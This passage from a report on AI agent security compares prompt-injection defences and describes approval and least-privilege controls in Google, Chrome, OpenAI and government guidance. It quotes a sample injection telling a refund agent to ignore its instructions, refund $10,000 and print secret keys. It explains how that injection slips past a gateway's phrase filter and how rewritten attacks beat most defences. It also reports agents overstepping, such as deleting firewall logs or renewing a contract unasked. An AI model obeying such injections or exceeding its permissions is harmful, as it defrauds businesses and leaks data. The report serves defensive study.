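| Permission Assistant, a model that judges each call | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0 points |
| AC4A, which writes one policy per task | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 points |

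Limiting the agent to a list of the tools each task needs, without restricting how it uses them, left 35.5% of the excess privilege open. The first four systems left much less open, and the differences among them are within the margin of error. They differ much more in completed tasks. Auto mode aims to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so it may allow many calls that are merely unnecessary, which could explain its high figure.

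One task shows how these systems can allow too much or too little. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which should rise to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct amount, but also zero and 0.01. CaMeL blocked all three amounts, probably because the new amount came from the notice, which an outsider could have written. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount.

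Sharma and colleagues could not usefully compare attack success, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence. The drop from 39.9% to 1.0% with Progent was measured on an older model, so newer models may gain less from it on the same attacks. Sharma and colleagues also did not measure delay or running costs, although all five systems add calls to a model.

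Attackers can also adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) used a model to rewrite injections repeatedly, based on whether earlier versions had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had stopped almost all the standard attacks, but the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent. One of the other four, a filter that had blocked every standard attack, let 28% of the rewritten attacks succeed.

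Across the defences Ma and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. Such a request gives a rule-writing model little information, and the attacker may have written the document that could provide the rest.

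## Adoption in products, standards and government guidance

A company can cite SAIF without applying its controls. Companies can also limit an agent's access or ask for approval without having heard of SAIF, so a product that asks before it spends money shows that its developer uses approval, not that the idea came from SAIF. CoSAI membership is also weak evidence of adoption. Microsoft and PayPal were founding sponsors, but helping to pay for a catalogue of controls does not show that a company's own agents follow it.

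### Google's refund agent

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, August 2026) describes a customer-service agent that Google released as open source for trying out defences. The agent reads a return request, writes a short Python script to work out any deductions, records the refund in the order database and sends a receipt. In the example attack, a customer with a damaged $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000, approve the transaction and print the server's environment variables, which can include secret keys.

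A line in the system prompt forbidding refunds above the order total would not be a dependable defence, Saboo and Dong argue, because an injection can override it and a model update can change how well the model follows it. They assume that an attacker can trick the model, and put three checks outside it:

- **Signatures:** The agent signs each database change with its own key, and the database rejects changes without a valid signature.
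- **A sandbox:** Scripts written by the agent run in isolation, with no network access and a five-second time limit.
- **A gateway:** Fixed rules screen messages and database commands for card numbers, secret keys, known attack phrases and excessive refunds.

Only the gateway limits the size of a refund. A deceived agent would sign a $10,000 refund with a valid key, so the signature would identify the agent but not stop the payment. The signature does help if someone later edits a $149 refund in the database, because it would no longer match.

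The post includes four automated tests of the gateway. The gateway must block a leaked payment token, a message demanding $10,000 and a database command that sets the refund to 10,000, and it must allow a refund of 149. The code printed in the post passes all four tests.

However, the test message differs from the attacker's. The test message starts "Ignore all safety directives", which matches a phrase on the gateway's list. The attacker's starts "Ignore all previous instructions", which does not match, because the nearest phrase on the list lacks the word "all". The list also contains "10,000.00", but the attacker writes "$10,000". The gateway as printed would therefore pass the attack on to the model and stop the refund only when the agent tried to write it to the database. This is a good argument for limiting actions instead of relying on filters for suspicious wording.

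The refund limit is only a sketch. It checks whether the text "149.00" appears in the database command and does not compare the refund with the order. It would refuse a correct $80 refund on another order, and it would accept a $10,000 refund if "149.00" appeared elsewhere in the command. A real shop would have to look up the order total. The tests also use fixed strings, so they do not measure how well the whole agent resists an attacker who keeps trying.

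Nobody approves refunds in this design. Saboo and Dong do not mention SAIF or CoSAI, but in SAIF's terms they built the kind of limits Agent Permissions calls for and left out Agent User Control. Asking the user for approval would not help here, because the user is the attacker and would approve the $10,000. The approval would have to come from the shop's staff, and SAIF's phrase "user approval" does not make that clear.

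### Confirmations and site limits in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser uses both user approval and least-privilege permissions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google designed these controls for an agent that can click and type on websites, including sites where the user is logged in. An attacker could use a product review to try to make such an agent send money or leak private data. Parker writes that the team built on "agent security principles" but does not name SAIF.

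Chrome asks the user to confirm at three points. The first is before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a banking or medical one, which Chrome recognises from a fixed list. The second is before the agent signs in with a saved password, though the model has no direct access to the passwords. The third is before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action, when the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or let the user complete the step. Google says only that the agent "will try" because recognising that a button on an unfamiliar page commits the user to something takes judgement, whereas Chrome can check a web address against a list. Parker says Google is still improving the accuracy of these checks.

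Users can also follow the agent's steps in a work log and pause the agent or take over at any time. This adds human-on-the-loop oversight to the confirmations.

The access limits apply to origins, which are roughly individual websites. For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins. The agent may only read some of these, but may also click and type on others. An agent shopping for dinner might read a recipe site and fill a basket on a grocer's site. Chrome would hide content from unrelated origins, such as an advertisement embedded in the recipe page, so any instructions in it would never reach the model. The agent can propose another site, but the gating function, which is not exposed to web content, has to approve it. Conseca protects its rule-writing model in much the same way.

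Google's initial version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act. Parker says Google wanted to see how real tasks ran into the limits before tuning them.

Chrome also has a fixed check against leaking data through web addresses, a risk that user approval handles badly. When the model writes an address, Chrome restricts it to known, public ones, so an address with a user's account balance added to the end would normally fail the check. The agent could still type private data into a form on a site it is allowed to use.

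A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and can veto it if it does not serve the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Google Cloud describes the same critic and site limits as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. Google runs automated attacks against these defences and offers outsiders up to $20,000 for breaking the security boundaries. Parker gives no attack success rates, so the account is good evidence of what Google designed but weaker evidence of how well it works.

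### CoSAI's references to other standards

The CoSAI Risk Map links many of its controls to entries in other catalogues, so that a company already working with one of those can find the matching CoSAI control. In June 2026, Agent Permissions had references to three:

- **MITRE ATLAS**, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them: mitigation AML.M0028
- **The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications**, a list of risks from a software security group: LLM06, "Excessive Agency"
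- **The AI Risk Management Framework** of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): MS-2.11 and GV-6.2

The OWASP reference is a close match, since excessive agency includes giving an agent more permissions than it needs. The NIST references are much looser. In its November 2025 notes on how it made the links, CoSAI uses MS-2.11 for another control with the explanation "access controls and authentication", but in NIST's framework MS-2.11 covers evaluating fairness and bias. GV-6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in third-party systems. The notes also expand "MS" as "Manage" instead of "Measure". Anyone using the table to prepare for an audit should read NIST's text first.

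Agent User Control had no references, but this doesn't mean that other bodies ignore human approval. CoSAI's first round of this work covered eight controls, including Agent Permissions but not Agent User Control. Its fields were still empty in June, although several newer controls already had entries. Agent User Control does connect to OWASP indirectly, because CoSAI links it to rogue actions and links rogue actions to "Excessive Agency".

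CoSAI calls its mappings to other bodies' frameworks a "best-effort" interpretation and says that those bodies have not endorsed them. A mapping to NIST therefore means that CoSAI's volunteers considered a control similar to something in NIST's framework, not that NIST has adopted the control or that a company applying it meets the framework.

### OpenAI's guide for companies

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, briefly mentions SAIF, listing it with work by NIST, OWASP and others as examples of frameworks and protocols, many of which are being extended to cover agents. OpenAI does not say that it applies SAIF's controls or tell readers to apply them.

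OpenAI's advice is close to the user-approval and least-privilege controls in Google's Secure AI Framework and the CoSAI Risk Map. It says companies should give an agent only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task takes, and should require "an independent check" before the agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The check can be made by a person or by policy software outside the model. The software option matters because a support agent may contact hundreds of customers a day.

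OpenAI's example of an invoice agent shows a gap in rules based on amounts and suppliers. The agent tries to renew the company's expiring subscription to a document-signing service so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier may be approved and the price within the limit, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. CoSAI's sample payment rule would allow the payment if the risk score was low enough, because none of its five conditions covers the payment's purpose. OpenAI wants the agent's authority tied to the task, so that routine invoices go ahead and new commitments go to someone who can decide on them.

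Permissions can also become too broad without anyone changing them. An update may let a read-only connector write data, and OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until the connector's owner has reviewed it. Tools also need to be tested together, because an agent that can both read private records and send messages outside the company could leak those records, which neither permission would allow alone.

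When an action needs approval, OpenAI says the reviewer should see its effect, what it changes and where any data will go, "not merely the name of a familiar service". Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports this. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent may leave a credential valid at another service, so security teams need to be able to revoke that access separately.

### Government guidance

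On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency, publishes the full text. Singapore had launched a framework on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the government body responsible for the country's digital industry, updated it in June as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Both documents advise organisations but create no legal duties.

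Neither the joint guidance nor Singapore's guidance mentions SAIF or CoSAI. The joint guidance refers readers to OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST. Singapore's reading list includes the May 2025 paper by Díaz and colleagues, so the Singaporean drafters knew Google's reasoning, but they do not credit any recommendation to the paper. The advice in both documents nevertheless addresses the same subjects as the two controls.

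| | Joint guidance | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable uses | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Uses whose remaining risk the organisation can accept |
| Actions that need approval | High-impact actions and those where errors are costly, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and deletion of critical records | High-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, sent messages and permanent deletion, plus unusual behaviour |
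| Who sets the threshold | System designers or operators, never the agent | The organisation, with the option of extra limits set by users |
| Checks on human oversight | Test whether the agent can get around it | Track how often reviewers reject or change actions, and how quickly they respond |
| Access | The minimum for the task, checked again at each request, with temporary credentials for privileged actions | The minimum for the task, limited to a period or session, and no broader than the user's own rights |

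The joint guidance is more restrictive about where to use agents at all, limiting them to low-risk tasks. It still gives advice on high-stakes actions, partly to stop an agent approved for simple work from moving into riskier work by itself. Its list of actions that need approval includes outgoing network traffic, so it also covers leaks through web addresses, but an operator would need to approve known destinations in advance to keep the number of requests manageable.

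One of the agencies' scenarios shows how the controls overlap. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. Limiting write access to patching would have prevented the deletion, and so would holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, as ASD's ACSC advises. CoSAI's delegation rule would also have prevented it if the employee had no right to delete the logs directly.

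IMDA focuses more on the people giving approval. It suggests that a low rejection rate or very quick answers may mean reviewers are approving without thinking. These warning signs are useful but hard to interpret when most requests are harmless. Planting a dangerous request, as in Anthropic's study, would test reviewers more directly. IMDA also says an agent should treat an action as refused when nobody is available to respond.

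IMDA admits that the technology for controlling agents' access lags behind its advice. Current systems usually grant fixed permissions to a single identity, and they work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different rights or creates other agents to help it.

### What companies told Singapore's regulator

The same framework includes case studies from companies that use agents. A government collected these companies' own accounts as examples of good practice, so they show how organisations can apply such controls but not how many do so.

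Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent. The company first scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production releases.

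This combines the controls sensibly, with approval for moderately risky work and no access for the most dangerous. The weak point is the first group of actions, which Dayos considers fully reversible. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential folder, revoking that access two weeks later does not undo what that person has read.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but asks before it edits them, runs shell commands or makes network requests. Permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while permission for a shell command can last for a whole project. To make lasting permissions safer, CodeBuddy asks again when a command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, for example because it also writes an unexpected file. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which addresses the problem of prompts that show a command but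 not its effects.

Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One test checked whether an agent filling in applications for social assistance would leave out personal details that an application did not need. IMDA reports that the agent included them in "a significant number of cases", sometimes because it judged them relevant and sometimes because it assumed it should use everything it had been given. IMDA says the findings could lead to more specific prompts, but according to its own advice, a limit outside the model would be more reliable, such as the reference monitor that SAIF suggests for filling in forms.
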